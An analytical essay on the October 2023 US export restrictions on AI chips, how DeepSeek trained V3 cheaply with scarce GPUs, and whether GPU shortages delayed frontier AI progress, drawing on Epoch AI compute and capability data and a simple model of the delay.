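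### The 2023 rule

The Bureau of Industry and Security closed the gap on 17 October 2023. According to its *Commerce Strengthens Restrictions on Advanced Computing Semiconductors* (2023), connection speed no longer counted, and a chip needed a licence if it exceeded either of two performance limits. Mondaq, a legal analysis site, lists these as the old score of 4,800, and a score of at least 1,600 combined with a "performance density" (the score divided by the chip's area in square millimetres) of at least 5.92.

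Dropping the test of connection speed was enough to cover the A800 and H800, since both chips score above 4,800, although Export Compliance Daily reported that officials expected the density limit to cover them. The density limit closed a different loophole, in which a company buys many small chips that together do the work of a few restricted ones.

The rule left little room for another workaround. Without a licence, Nvidia could export a chip as large as the H100 only if it had at most about 30% of the H100's speed, and the company had to notify the government before exporting anything close to that limit. The South China Morning Post's *Tech war* reported that Nvidia then offered Chinese customers three replacements, the H20, L20 and L2.

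The rule was due to take effect in mid-November, but on 23 October the government told Nvidia that it applied immediately. A filing quoted in Fox Business' *Nvidia says US sped up export curbs on AI chips* lists the A100, A800, H100, H800 and L40S among the affected products.

The change of date mattered because Nvidia had been hurrying to deliver. Fortune (2023), citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that the rule might force Nvidia to cancel $5 billion of Chinese orders for advanced chips. Nvidia's worldwide sales of data-centre products from August to October were $14.5 billion. The company had already filled its Chinese orders for 2023 and was trying to ship some of its 2024 orders before the deadline. The Chinese orders are better evidence of demand than a company's wish for more GPUs, though buyers who expected a ban had good reason to order more than they immediately needed.

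### A shortage that money could not lawfully end

After October 2023, a Chinese start-up could not receive restricted chips unless the US government licensed the sale, even if it paid more in advance, signed a longer contract or waited. Those options had been open to an American start-up that could not get H100s in August 2023, when the wait was about six months. In February 2024 Nvidia's finance chief, Colette Kress, said that the US government had not granted the company a licence to ship restricted chips to China, according to Fortune (2024). TSMC's new packaging lines shortened the wait elsewhere but did not help Chinese buyers who could not get chips without a licence.

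Kress also said that China's share of Nvidia's data-centre revenue had fallen to a mid-single-digit percentage, from as much as 25% previously. If the share was still 25% in August to October 2023, Chinese sales would have fallen from $3.6 billion to about $0.9 billion in the next quarter. Nvidia's data-centre revenue nevertheless rose by $3.9 billion, because other customers were waiting for everything it could make. Packaging limited the total number of chips, so the rule probably moved chips from Chinese buyers to everyone else and slightly eased the shortage for American developers.

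Chinese developers could still use the chips they had already bought. DeepSeek grew out of High-Flyer, a hedge fund Liang founded, which built up its stockpile before most people had heard of large language models. According to Fortune (2025), one of his business partners recalled that Liang wanted a cluster of 10,000 chips, which the partner had thought only giants such as ByteDance and Alibaba could build. By 2023 High-Flyer had 10,000 A100s, equivalent to about 3,200 H100s. ChinaTalk's *Deepseek*, a translated interview, describes High-Flyer as the only Chinese company outside the technology giants with such a reserve.

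Chinese developers could also try to use chips in other countries. The 2023 rule required a licence to sell controlled chips anywhere in the world to companies with headquarters, or an ultimate parent, in China. According to *Semiconductor and Advanced Computing Export Control Rules* (2023), a guide by the law firm Squire Patton Boggs, this was meant to stop such companies from training models on servers they set up abroad. But a Chinese developer could still rent GPUs from a foreign company. In October 2023 the bureau had only asked for public comments on the risks of cloud rental and had not yet decided what to do about it.

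Smuggling is the hardest part to measure. The bureau extended its licence requirements to more countries partly because of reports that buyers had diverted restricted chips through third countries, but it did not say how many. Outsiders' estimates of a Chinese company's chips are poor evidence of smuggling because they usually count legal and illegal chips together. ChinaTalk quotes a guess by Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis that DeepSeek had at least 50,000 Hopper GPUs. That family includes the H800, which was legal to export until October 2023, and the H20, which Nvidia designed to comply with the later rule.

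Liang may have admitted to some irregular purchases. In a leaked record of a May 2026 investor meeting, he said DeepSeek needed Huawei's chips less than its bigger competitors did because it could "acquire some noncompliant chips", according to ChinaTalk's *The DeepSeek Thesis*. He did not say which rules the chips broke, how many there were or how DeepSeek got them.

### What DeepSeek-V3 cost to train

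In July 2024, an interviewer asked Liang whether he planned to raise money. He answered that money had never been DeepSeek's problem and that "bans on shipments of advanced chips are the problem". High-Flyer funded DeepSeek, which was not looking for investors, so Liang had less reason than most chief executives to exaggerate a shortage.

Five months later the company released DeepSeek-V3. By its own tests, the model beat every other model that anyone could download and was comparable to GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, although it knew fewer facts in English. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) gives the training costs in unusual detail:

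| Stage | H800 GPU-hours | Cost at $2 per GPU-hour |
|---|---|---|
| Main training on 14.8 trillion tokens | 2,664,000 | $5.328 million |
| Extension to longer texts | 119,000 | $0.238 million |
| Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning | 5,000 | $0.010 million |
| Total | 2,788,000 | $5.576 million |

DeepSeek used 2,048 H800s, so the full training run would take about 57 days. Meta needed 30.84 million GPU-hours to train Llama 3.1 405B, 11 times as many as DeepSeek.

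The $5.6 million is what DeepSeek would have paid to rent the GPUs for those hours at an assumed price, not what it spent to develop the model. DeepSeek stated that the figure leaves out earlier research and test runs on designs, methods and data. It also leaves out salaries and the price of the GPUs. At 2023 H100 server prices, 2,048 GPUs would have cost $77 million to $97 million. V3 also learned some of its reasoning from outputs of R1, another DeepSeek model, whose training is not in the total.

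V3's final training run cost $5.6 million. If Cottier and colleagues' range of 1.2 to 4 times the cost of the final run applies, the whole computing bill, including experiments, was $7–22 million, so a company with only $5.6 million could not have produced V3. The total is still far below the $62 million that Llama 3.1 405B would have cost Meta at $2 per GPU-hour, which doesn't include experiments.

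### How DeepSeek saved computing

V3 is a mixture-of-experts model. Most of its layers contain many small networks, called experts, and each token uses only a few of them, whereas an ordinary language model uses all its parameters for every token. When a token reaches one of these layers, the model scores how well the token matches each expert. It sends the token to the eight experts with the highest scores, and also to a shared part of the layer that handles every token. It then adds up the results, giving more weight to the experts with higher scores.

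V3 has 671 billion parameters in total but uses only 37 billion for any one token. Only those count in the usual formula for training compute:

6 × 37 × 10⁹ × 14.8 × 10¹² ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP

Training DeepSeek-V3 took about a twelfth of the computation that Meta used for Llama 3.1 405B. If V3 had used all 671 billion of its parameters for every token, training would have taken 18 times as much computation. The GPUs still have to store all the parameters, so the design doesn't save memory.

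If too many tokens go to the same expert, the GPUs that hold it fall behind while others sit idle. Earlier designs penalised this during training, which could make the model less accurate. DeepSeek instead added an adjustable number to the score used to choose each expert. After every training step, it lowered the number for overloaded experts and raised it for underused ones.

A mixture of experts also creates a lot of network traffic. The experts are on different servers, so tokens have to travel to them and back at every mixture-of-experts layer. DeepSeek found that this took about as much time as the arithmetic. To reduce the traffic, it limited each token to experts on at most four servers. InfiniBand, the slower network between servers, delivers one copy of the token to each server, and the faster NVLink connections inside the server pass it on to the right GPUs. A token with eight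 experts crosses the slower network at most four times instead of eight. DeepSeek also scheduled the work so that GPUs could send one batch of data while calculating with another.

The H800's weakness was NVLink, the connection between GPUs inside a server. DeepSeek gives its speed as 160 gigabytes per second, probably in one direction, compared with 450 in one direction for the H100. DeepSeek's connections between servers ran at 50 gigabytes per second, the same as Meta's. Meta split every grid of numbers between the eight GPUs in a server, which puts a heavy load on NVLink. DeepSeek saved enough memory elsewhere to avoid this split. Of all V3's design choices, this looks most like a response to the export rules, although DeepSeek explained it only as a way to avoid a resource-intensive method.

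### Smaller numbers and a smaller memory

DeepSeek did most of the multiplication with 8-bit numbers instead of the usual 16-bit ones. In theory, an H800 can do twice as many 8-bit operations per second as 16-bit ones, and the data need half as much memory and network bandwidth. But 8 bits can represent only a narrow range of values. Engineers scale each grid of numbers so that the largest fits, and a single extreme value can then shrink the small ones to nearly zero.

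DeepSeek limited the damage by scaling small groups of numbers separately, using strips of 128 for the data passing through the model and blocks of 128 by 128 for its parameters, so an extreme value affected only its own group. The H800 also rounded too much when adding long lists of 8-bit products, with errors of nearly 2% in one test, so DeepSeek moved the running total to more precise 32-bit circuits after every 128 products. It kept the most sensitive steps, such as attention and the choice of experts, at higher precision. In trials on two smaller models, the training error stayed within 0.25% of the error with 16-bit arithmetic.

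Its compressed attention memory mostly saves computing after training. To produce each new token, a model looks back at earlier ones, and it normally stores two long lists of numbers for each of them, called keys and values. With long texts and many users, these fill a GPU's memory. DeepSeek's method, multi-head latent attention, multiplies each token's data by a grid that shrinks it to a short list:

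**short list = shrinking grid × token's data**

**keys and values = expanding grids × short list**

The model stores only the short list and a small record of the token's position, and works out the rest when needed. According to the introduction to Liang's 2024 interview, this cuts the memory to 5–13% of what the usual method needs. One server could then handle many more users at once.

Nearly all of the elevenfold saving came from doing less arithmetic for each token. Dividing V3's 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations by the GPU-hours of its main training gives about 340 trillion useful operations per second on each H800, and the same calculation for Llama 3.1 405B gives about 340 trillion on each H100. DeepSeek's GPUs therefore did no more useful work per second than Meta's, even though 8-bit arithmetic should have made them up to twice as fast. The 8-bit numbers and careful scheduling seem to have compensated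 for the extra traffic and slower connections, which would otherwise have used up part of the saving.

### Did scarcity make DeepSeek efficient?

Statements by DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, support the view that scarcity pushed the company to design more efficient models. He said in 2024 that DeepSeek studied new designs to get stronger models out of limited resources. In 2026 he told investors that Chinese developers might have a lasting cost advantage because American companies did not have to save and so did not learn how, according to a translation by the consultancy Momentum Works. Meta's design choice for Llama 3 fits this explanation. Meta considered a mixture of experts but chose the conventional design because it was more stable to train, and that choice is easier for a company that can use 16,384 H100s to train one model.

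But most of the ideas came from companies that had plenty of chips. The V3 report cites 2017 work on mixtures of experts, led by Noam Shazeer, and Nvidia built 8-bit arithmetic into the H100 for all its customers. OpenAI, which faced no export ban, also cut its input token price by more than 90% between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, in less than two years. Attention compression was DeepSeek's own invention. Liang said it began when a young researcher looked at how attention methods had developed and thought of an alternative, which a team then spent months getting to work.

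Other Chinese developers are a better test of whether scarcity makes developers efficient, because the same export rules applied to them. In 2024 Liang estimated that they needed about four times as much computing as the best foreign developers to get the same result. He attributed half of the gap to model design and training methods and half to less efficient use of data. He also said that the big Chinese companies had much higher costs than DeepSeek when they matched its prices that May. If scarcity were enough to make developers efficient, most Chinese developers should have been ahead of American ones, or at least catching up. The test is not conclusive, because the A800 and H800 had been legal to import until nine months before Liang's estimate and the biggest companies had more chips to begin with.

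The leaked record of the investor meeting is the best available source on how Liang later saw the question. An institution that had invested in DeepSeek confirmed that the record was genuine, according to *梁文锋3小时44分钟闭门会聊了什么* (李 and 温, 2026), an article in the Chinese newspaper National Business Daily. Feng (2026) noted in *DeepSeek founder Liang Wenfeng’s surprising philosophy revealed in leak* that DeepSeek had not confirmed it. Speech-recognition software produced the text, so individual numbers may be wrong.

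Liang gave two reasons for DeepSeek's low costs. The first was scarcity, since he said that a more efficient design lets a company with limited computing train a larger model. The second was that cheap AI was part of DeepSeek's purpose, because its staff were ordinary people who knew that users had to pay. He added that a commercial company had little incentive to be so efficient. By this account, DeepSeek would have worked on efficiency even with plenty of chips, but perhaps less urgently.

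He was much clearer about how scarcity had limited DeepSeek. He said the company believed larger models would be better and that only a lack of computing power stopped it from building them. It had chosen the size of its models to fit its resources and was still far from finding out where the benefits of scale end. He thought the world's largest model used about 800 billion parameters per token, while the largest Chinese models used only tens of billions. No American developer has confirmed the 800 billion figure, but DeepSeek's V3 uses 37 billion, which fits his estimate for Chinese models.

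A summary in 虎嗅网's *梁文锋投资者交流会* (2026) puts DeepSeek's computing power at about 20,000 H100-class chips, less than half of Patel's earlier guess. Liang had a reason to give investors a low figure, since he was explaining what their money was for. If the figure is right, DeepSeek had about as much computing power in May 2026 as Musk said xAI needed to train Grok 2 two years earlier.

*DeepSeek's Liang Wenfeng says China trails US AI* (Li, 2026) reports that Liang put China 6 to 18 months behind the United States and blamed a lack of computing power more than a lack of talent. He argued that even the apparent difference in talent came from computing, because researchers with fewer chips can try fewer experiments. This is a serious objection to the idea that scarcity produces efficiency, since new methods also need testing. DeepSeek, for example, could trust 8-bit training only after trial runs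 of about a trillion tokens each. Liang also considered high-quality labelled data a weakness, which he attributed mainly to American companies having started earlier.

By 2026 money had become a problem as well. DeepSeek raised 50 billion yuan (about $7 billion), but Liang told investors that even all of it would not be enough to train a model as large as the biggest American ones. He estimated that doing so would take 50,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips or 200,000 of Huawei's Ascend 950s, not counting chips for research. Huawei had allocated DeepSeek 16,000 Ascend 950s, 8% of the number needed, and had sold more to bigger Chinese internet companies. Liang no longer considered software the main obstacle to using Chinese chips. According to 虎嗅网's summary, the remaining constraint was how many the manufacturers could produce.

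## Did the shortages slow frontier AI progress?

The shortages may have delayed frontier AI progress by some months, but outsiders cannot detect a lasting slowdown. From GPT-4 in March 2023 to Grok 3 in February 2025, the compute used for the largest known training run grew about fivefold a year, roughly as fast as before the shortage. The best benchmark scores barely rose for almost a year after GPT-4, then climbed quickly while TSMC was still telling investors that it could not package enough chips. It is much harder to know what developers would have learned from experiments they lacked the GPUs to run.

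### Scarcity in years of record supply

Developers complained of scarcity while chip sales were breaking records. Epoch AI estimates that the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022, with a 90% confidence interval of 2.7 to 4.1. Growth was far from steady, however. Adding up Epoch AI's median estimates for each type of chip gives these quarterly sales for the two designers with data from 2022:

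| Quarter | Nvidia (thousand H100-equivalents) | Google (thousand H100-equivalents) |
|---|---|---|
| April – June 2022 | 71 | – |
| July – September 2022 | 74 | – |
| October – December 2022 | 77 | 14 (part of the quarter) |
| January – March 2023 | 92 | 25 |
| April – June 2023 | 212 | 33 |
| July – September 2023 | 343 | 51 |
| October – December 2023 | 450 | 84 |
| January – March 2024 | 571 | 121 |
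| April – June 2024 | 682 | 142 |
| July – September 2024 | 832 | 183 |

Nvidia's sales rose by less than 30% between spring 2022 and early 2023, then almost fivefold by the end of 2023. ChatGPT therefore took off near the end of a year in which supply had hardly grown. In an October 2026 update, Epoch AI estimated growth at roughly sixfold in 2023 and about 2.5-fold a year since 2024.

Chip sales also take time to increase the computing power in use. An older Epoch AI series estimates the total computing power of Nvidia chips in use, allowing three months for installation and removing chips that have failed. It shows growth of 2.6-fold in 2022, 1.7-fold in 2023 and 2.7-fold in 2024. Growth in 2023 was the slowest of any year from 2020 to 2024, even though sales surged most that year. The series relies on a sample of data centres that covers about a fifth of Nvidia's revenue, so the exact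 rates are uncertain, but the slowdown in 2023 is consistent with the flat sales of 2022. It helps to explain why developers felt short of GPUs while Nvidia was reporting record revenue.

GPU supply grew very fast, but demand was growing too, so the shortage could persist or get worse. Whether the shortage slowed AI progress depends on what developers would have done with more chips.

### The largest training runs

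If the shortage held back frontier models, the largest training runs should have grown more slowly than usual. Epoch AI analyzed data up to May 2024 and found that the compute used for leading models had been growing four- to fivefold a year. It tested this by projecting forward from GPT-3, which took about 3 × 10²³ FLOP in 2020, to GPT-4 and Gemini Ultra. The table gives those two projections and extends the same calculation to later models. The estimates for individual models come from a separate Epoch AI list.

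| Model | Date | Estimated compute (10²⁵ FLOP) | Precision of estimate | Projected record (10²⁵ FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 2.1 | Low | 1–3 |
| Gemini 1.0 Ultra | December 2023 | 5.0 | Low | 4–8 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | July 2024 | 3.8 | High | 10–24 |
| Grok 2 | August 2024 | 3.0 | High | 10–26 |
| Grok 3 | February 2025 | 46 | High | 21–61 |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | 6.4 | Low | 22–63 |

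Growth in training compute did not slow over the period from GPT-4 to Grok 3 as a whole. Grok 3 used about 22 times as much compute as GPT-4 and came out just under two years later, a growth rate of 4.9 times a year.

For 14 months after Google announced Gemini Ultra, however, no developer released a model known to have used more compute. Just before Grok 3 came out, the record for training compute was about a year behind the trend of fourfold annual growth and a year and a half behind the fivefold trend. If chips ordered in 2023 arrived late, the effect should have appeared at roughly this time.

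The gap is weak evidence that chip shortages were the cause. Records come in jumps, so the latest one always falls behind a smooth trend until a developer beats it. OpenAI was the developer most likely to beat Gemini Ultra, and its staff attributed GPT-4.5's long development mainly to problems other than chip shortages. Google did not depend on Nvidia's allocation, but as far as is known it did not train a larger model in 2024 either. Meta could have used more of its H100s for Llama 3.1 405B by taking them from other work.

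Some of the estimates are also very rough. When a developer publishes too little, Epoch AI infers training compute from a model's benchmark scores. In tests on models with known compute, this method was wrong by a factor of 2.2 on average, and the 90% range extended to a factor of five. GPT-4.5's figure appears to have been inferred this way. A fivefold error in either direction would put it between 1.3 × 10²⁵ and 3.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP, which overlaps most of the range implied by reports of its cost. Even 3.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP would leave the 14-month gap unchanged, because Grok 3 came out first and used more training compute.

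Statistical estimates are too imprecise to show whether growth in training compute slowed in 2023. For all notable models released between February 2022 and May 2024, Epoch AI estimated growth of 4.4-fold a year, with a 90% interval from 1.5 to 11.8. That range includes both a severe slowdown and a sharp acceleration.

Training runs can stop growing without a chip shortage, as the largest known runs seemed to do again later, when chips were far more plentiful. Epoch AI lists Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025, as the largest known run, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, less than 10% more than Grok 3. Developers have published little about their training since early 2025, so some may have done larger runs in secret, but they also had good reasons not to. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports that the big companies put much of their computing into experiments and more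 efficient methods. Grok 4 was trained on more data than any earlier model, yet reviewers did not find it markedly better than smaller models such as GPT-5.

### Was there a pause in capabilities?

Training compute is an input, and a developer that uses it better can make progress without using more. The Epoch Capabilities Index is an attempt to measure the output. It combines scores on many benchmarks into one scale, on which Claude 3.5 Sonnet has 130 points and GPT-5 has 150. These are some of the scores from Epoch AI's September 2026 data:

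| Model | Release | Score | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 126.2 | 120.8–130.1 |
| Claude 3 Opus | February 2024 | 126.5 | 122.1–128.9 |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 128.8 | 124.2–130.7 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (updated) | October 2024 | 134.3 | 129.9–138.7 |
| o1 | December 2024 | 142.7 | 140.9–143.7 |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | 137.6 | 134.9–139.4 |

The best score rose by only 0.3 points in the 11 months after GPT-4. It had risen by about 7 points in the year before, from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4, on an earlier version of the index that goes back further. This looks like the pause in progress that some people predicted in 2023, but GPT-4's score has a wide uncertainty interval, so the true change after GPT-4 could be a few points higher or lower.

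Most of this pause came too early for the shortage to explain. A large model takes months to train and then needs fine-tuning and testing, so chips missing in summer 2023 would mainly have held back models due at the end of that year or later. GPT-4's lead is a simpler explanation, since its rivals needed almost a year to catch up. They were improving fast in the meantime. Meta's best model went from 113.6 points in July 2023 to 122.6 the following April, although catching up is easier than setting a record.

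The pause in scores also did not coincide with the pause in the growth of training runs. The record for training compute did not rise from December 2023 to February 2025, but the best score rose by more than 16 points in that period, mostly in the second half of 2024. If frontier progress had depended mainly on larger training runs, scores should have risen little in 2024.

### Why progress sped up in 2024

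Several analyses found that progress sped up in 2024, but they give different dates. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* fitted two connected straight lines to the best scores over four years. In the best fit, the lines met on 8 April 2024 and progress rose from 8.3 to 15.5 points a year. That date is very uncertain, with a 90% interval from March 2023 to August 2024. The speed-up is more certain, with a 90% interval of 1.3 to 3.1 times the earlier rate.

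The date of any acceleration matters because it would help distinguish between two explanations. H100s became easier to get early in 2024, so an acceleration in April would better fit the end of the worst shortage. OpenAI released its first reasoning models, early versions of o1, in September, so an acceleration that month would better fit the new method used to train them.

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) favours reasoning models as the explanation for faster progress. It fitted eight kinds of curve to four measures of capability and checked how well each curve predicted later results. On three of the four measures, the best predictor was two lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest. Reasoning models started higher and improved two to three times as fast as the others. In the September data, the best reasoning models gained 14 points a year, and the best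 non-reasoning models gained 6.

The fourth measure, a set of machine-learning tasks called WeirdML, showed no acceleration. Models get only five attempts to submit working code and cannot use outside tools. The three measures that showed faster progress focus heavily on mathematics and programming, where a computer can check answers automatically, so developers can train models by rewarding correct ones. Progress may not have sped up as much in other kinds of work. WeirdML also had only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so an acceleration could have gone unnoticed.

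Reasoning does not fully explain the faster progress, because some measures began to rise faster before OpenAI released o1. The evaluation group METR estimates how long tasks take people and tracks the task length at which AI models succeed half the time. *I'm confused by the change in the METR trend*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, puts the start of the faster trend in February or March 2024 and notes that it includes several models without built-in reasoning. Epoch AI's fit to METR's data puts the change in October. The index has a similar early rise. From GPT-4 Turbo in April 2024 to the updated Claude 3.5 Sonnet in October, the best score among ordinary models grew at about 12 points a year, twice their long-run rate. But six months is a short period, and GPT-4.5 raised the best score by only about 3 points over the next four months.

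Better access to chips could have caused that early rise, but probably not by allowing bigger training runs. Three models with fairly well-documented training compute are useful here:

- Llama 3.1 405B used 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP and scored 129.0.
- DeepSeek-V3, released five months later, used about a twelfth as much and scored 133.1.
- Grok 3 used about 140 times as much as DeepSeek-V3 and scored 139.1, slightly below DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model built on V3.

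R1 needed some additional training, which V3's total leaves out. Even so, better methods clearly mattered more in this period than a tenfold increase in the size of the final run. Comparing compute with scores for GPT-4o or Claude 3.5 Sonnet would prove much less, because Epoch AI inferred their compute from benchmark scores. There is at least one independent clue to Claude 3.5 Sonnet's compute. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the model cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train, which fits a run about the size of GPT-4's.

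More chips might still have helped indirectly. Reasoning models take many more GPUs to run because they generate long chains of text for every answer, and developers also needed GPUs to test the methods behind them. OpenAI might not have been able to develop and sell o1 with the GPUs it had in 2023. Chip supply and training methods were improving at the same time, so the index cannot show how much each contributed.

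### A rough calculation of the delay

The growth of supply makes it possible to translate a shortage of a given size into a delay. Suppose developers want a certain amount of compute, W, and receive only a fraction of it, *f*. If supply grows *g*-fold a year, they will have *f* × W × *g*ᵗ after *t* years. They reach W when *f* × *g*ᵗ = 1, so:

**delay in years = ln(1/*f*) ÷ ln(*g*)**

TSMC's chairman said in September 2023 that the company was trying to meet about 80% of its customers' needs. With *f* = 0.8 and *g* = 3.3, the delay is 0.223 ÷ 1.194 = 0.19 years, or about 2.2 months. If developers got only half of what they wanted, it is about 7 months. Epoch AI's other growth rates give somewhat different answers:

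| Share of wanted supply received | Supply grows 2.5-fold a year | 3.3-fold | 6-fold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 2.9 months | 2.2 months | 1.5 months |
| 50% | 9.1 months | 7.0 months | 4.6 months |
| 25% | 18.2 months | 13.9 months | 9.3 months |

This illustration shows that when supply is growing this fast, even a large shortfall puts buyers months behind, not years. It is not an estimate of what happened. Modeling the index as a logarithm of compute is reasonable because the index has risen in a roughly straight line since September 2024, while OpenAI's computing power has roughly quadrupled every year. If equal multiples of compute bring equal gains, losing a fifth of the supply sets progress back by a fixed number of months.

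The weakest assumption is that demand stays constant. Buyers who receive 80% of what they want in 2023 may want three times as much in 2024. If supply and demand grow at the same rate, buyers stay 2.2 months behind, and if demand grows faster, they fall further behind every year. TSMC repeatedly pushed back its forecast for the end of the shortage, which suggests that demand exceeded its expectations.

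The formula also treats all buyers alike, and no AI developer has published a figure like TSMC's 80% for the share of its own GPU demand that was met. Nvidia might have given favoured companies nearly all the GPUs they asked for and start-ups almost none, with the average still at 80%. Only the favoured companies were likely to train frontier models, so using the average probably overstates the delay at the frontier.

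Existing chips also shorten the delay. A developer with 10,000 GPUs that orders another 10,000 and receives 8,000 is short by a fifth of its order but only a tenth of its planned fleet. The formula then gives a delay of about one month instead of 2.2. But a developer that needs one large, linked cluster may have to wait until nearly all of it arrives, in which case the lead time predicts the delay better than the average growth of supply does.

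Delays this short would be very hard to see in the index. Ordinary models improve by 6 points a year, so a 2.2-month delay amounts to 1.1 points and a 7-month delay to 3.5 points, while GPT-4's interval alone is more than 9 points wide. The lack of a visible dip in 2023 or 2024 is therefore good evidence against a delay of several years, but almost no evidence against a delay of a few months.

### The case that more chips would have helped

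*Nvidia H100 GPUs* quotes Adam D'Angelo, the chief executive of Quora and a member of OpenAI's board, as saying that the shortage was limiting both product launches and model training, but that these limits were "not visible". He predicted that "things will accelerate once supply meets demand". His board seat gave him a good view of at least one frontier developer, although Quora also sold access to AI models and had an interest in cheaper computing.

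Progress did accelerate, but not in the way D'Angelo predicted. In July 2024, benchmark scores were already rising quickly while TSMC was still short of packaging capacity. Supply had not met demand, though it had come closer for some buyers. D'Angelo could still be right that progress would have been faster with more chips. This is hard to disprove because there is no public record of experiments that were never run.

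The Algorithmic Bridge's *The GPU Shortage Has Forced AI Companies to Take a Break* warned more broadly in 2023 that a break in progress could last until 2024. It argued that AI companies had been able to make up for a lack of chips, data or new algorithms by using more of the other two, but that all three were now running short at once. The forecast was roughly right about the timing, since the best score on the index stayed nearly flat until February 2024. It was also right that companies would find a way past the obstacles. Its claim that GPUs were the first obstacle is less convincing, because the pause began with GPT-4's release, before the worst of the shortage, and ended without a new record in training compute.

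More general evidence also suggests that compute mattered. Epoch AI estimates that larger scale accounted for about two-thirds of the improvement in language models over the decade to 2024. According to *Nvidia H100 GPUs*, Altman said that a lack of GPUs constrained OpenAI's training as well as its inference, though the company would choose more inference capacity if it had to choose.

That constraint would have done the most damage to experiments. Before a developer commits thousands of GPUs to a final run, it tries out designs, data and training methods on smaller models. Transformer reports that Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, said a company has to be sure of its algorithm before making the large bet. A developer short of GPUs may have to test fewer ideas, test them on models too small to be informative, or begin the final run with more doubts. More or bigger tests might have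 revealed the problem with GPT-4.5's data before the large run began, though nobody involved has said that a lack of GPUs limited those tests.

### How frontier developers could work around it

A single frontier training run needed only a small share of the world's GPU supply. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia sold about 7,100 H100s and H200s a day in the second quarter of 2024. Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B on 16,384 GPUs, equal to just over two days of those sales, and xAI's Memphis cluster had 100,000, equal to about two weeks. There were enough chips for many runs of that size, so a rich developer could train a frontier model by getting a larger share of the supply, even if the total fell far short of demand.

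OpenAI's share of the computing power from Nvidia chips increased in 2024. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI used 103,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2023 and 386,000 a year later. The estimates are based on OpenAI's own figures for electric power, which makes them more reliable than most guesses about its chips. OpenAI's computing power grew about 3.7-fold in 2024, while the total computing power of Nvidia chips in use grew 2.7-fold.

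Even at the end of 2023, OpenAI had far more compute than a model like GPT-4 required. At 40% utilisation, its 103,000 H100-equivalents could have repeated GPT-4's training in about six days. OpenAI could not have done this in practice, because it had to serve ChatGPT's users and its GPUs were not all in one cluster. But given this much compute, the total number of GPUs is unlikely to have kept OpenAI from training a somewhat larger model that winter.

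OpenAI's budget also suggests that the size of a frontier training run was at least partly a choice. Epoch AI estimates that final training runs took only about a tenth of what OpenAI spent on computing for research and development in 2024. OpenAI could have doubled its spending on final runs by cutting the rest by 11%, but chose not to, presumably because it expected to learn more from other work. Some of that other spending went on large models that OpenAI had not yet released, so it was not all small experiments. Still, any extra GPUs would not necessarily have gone into a bigger run.

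Developers could also run their chips for longer. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) found that the speed of the leading AI clusters grew 2.5-fold a year, as the number of chips and the speed of each chip both grew 1.6-fold. Epoch AI found that frontier training runs were also getting about 1.4 times longer every year. A developer with 71% of the chips it wanted could do the same amount of computation by training 1.4 times as long. A 90-day run would then take 36 days longer, a much shorter delay than the wait for a new cluster in 2023.

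More chips would have helped less where data or electricity was the tighter limit. GPT-4.5's team said data was the tighter limit, and Zuckerberg said electricity was. In those cases, a 20% increase in chips would have produced less than a 20% increase in useful training. Extra chips would still have helped, since a developer could have used them to test more ways of making better use of its data.

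Frontier developers can grow faster than the world's supply of compute only while other users have enough chips for them to take. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that the five best-equipped frontier developers together used less than half of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025. In its simple example, the top two have 20% of the total and grow a third faster than the world does. Their share doubles in two and a half years and reaches about 80% within five. After that, they can grow only as fast as chip production does. Frontier developers were much further from that limit in 2023. OpenAI's 103,000 H100-equivalents were about a tenth of what Nvidia and Google had sold from the start of 2022 to September 2023, and a smaller share of the world's total.

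### Can researchers make up for missing compute?

If the shortage slowed frontier progress mainly by limiting experiments, the size of the slowdown depends on how well researchers can manage with fewer experiments. Economists measure how easily one input can replace another with the elasticity of substitution. When this elasticity is above one, compute and researchers are substitutes, and a company short of GPUs can hire more people or plan its experiments more carefully instead. When it is below one, they are complements, and extra researchers achieve little without extra compute. In the extreme case of zero, each researcher needs a fixed amount of compute.

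*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) estimated this elasticity from data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Compute and researchers were substitutes in its basic model, but complements in a second model that assumes useful experiments have to grow along with frontier models. Data on four companies cannot show which model is right, and the companies' behaviour is ambiguous too. DeepSeek found more efficient methods with few chips, but its founder also said that having fewer chips meant trying fewer ideas.

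The second model would make the shortage more damaging than the delay formula implies. Suppose research needs compute and people in fixed proportions, and a developer has only 80% of the GPUs its researchers could use. It then makes 9.6 months of progress every year. It is 2.4 months behind after one year, about the same as in the formula, but 4.8 months behind after two, and the delay keeps growing as long as the shortage lasts. With half the GPUs its researchers could use, it would be a full year behind after two years. If compute and researchers are good substitutes, the same developer might lose only a few weeks.
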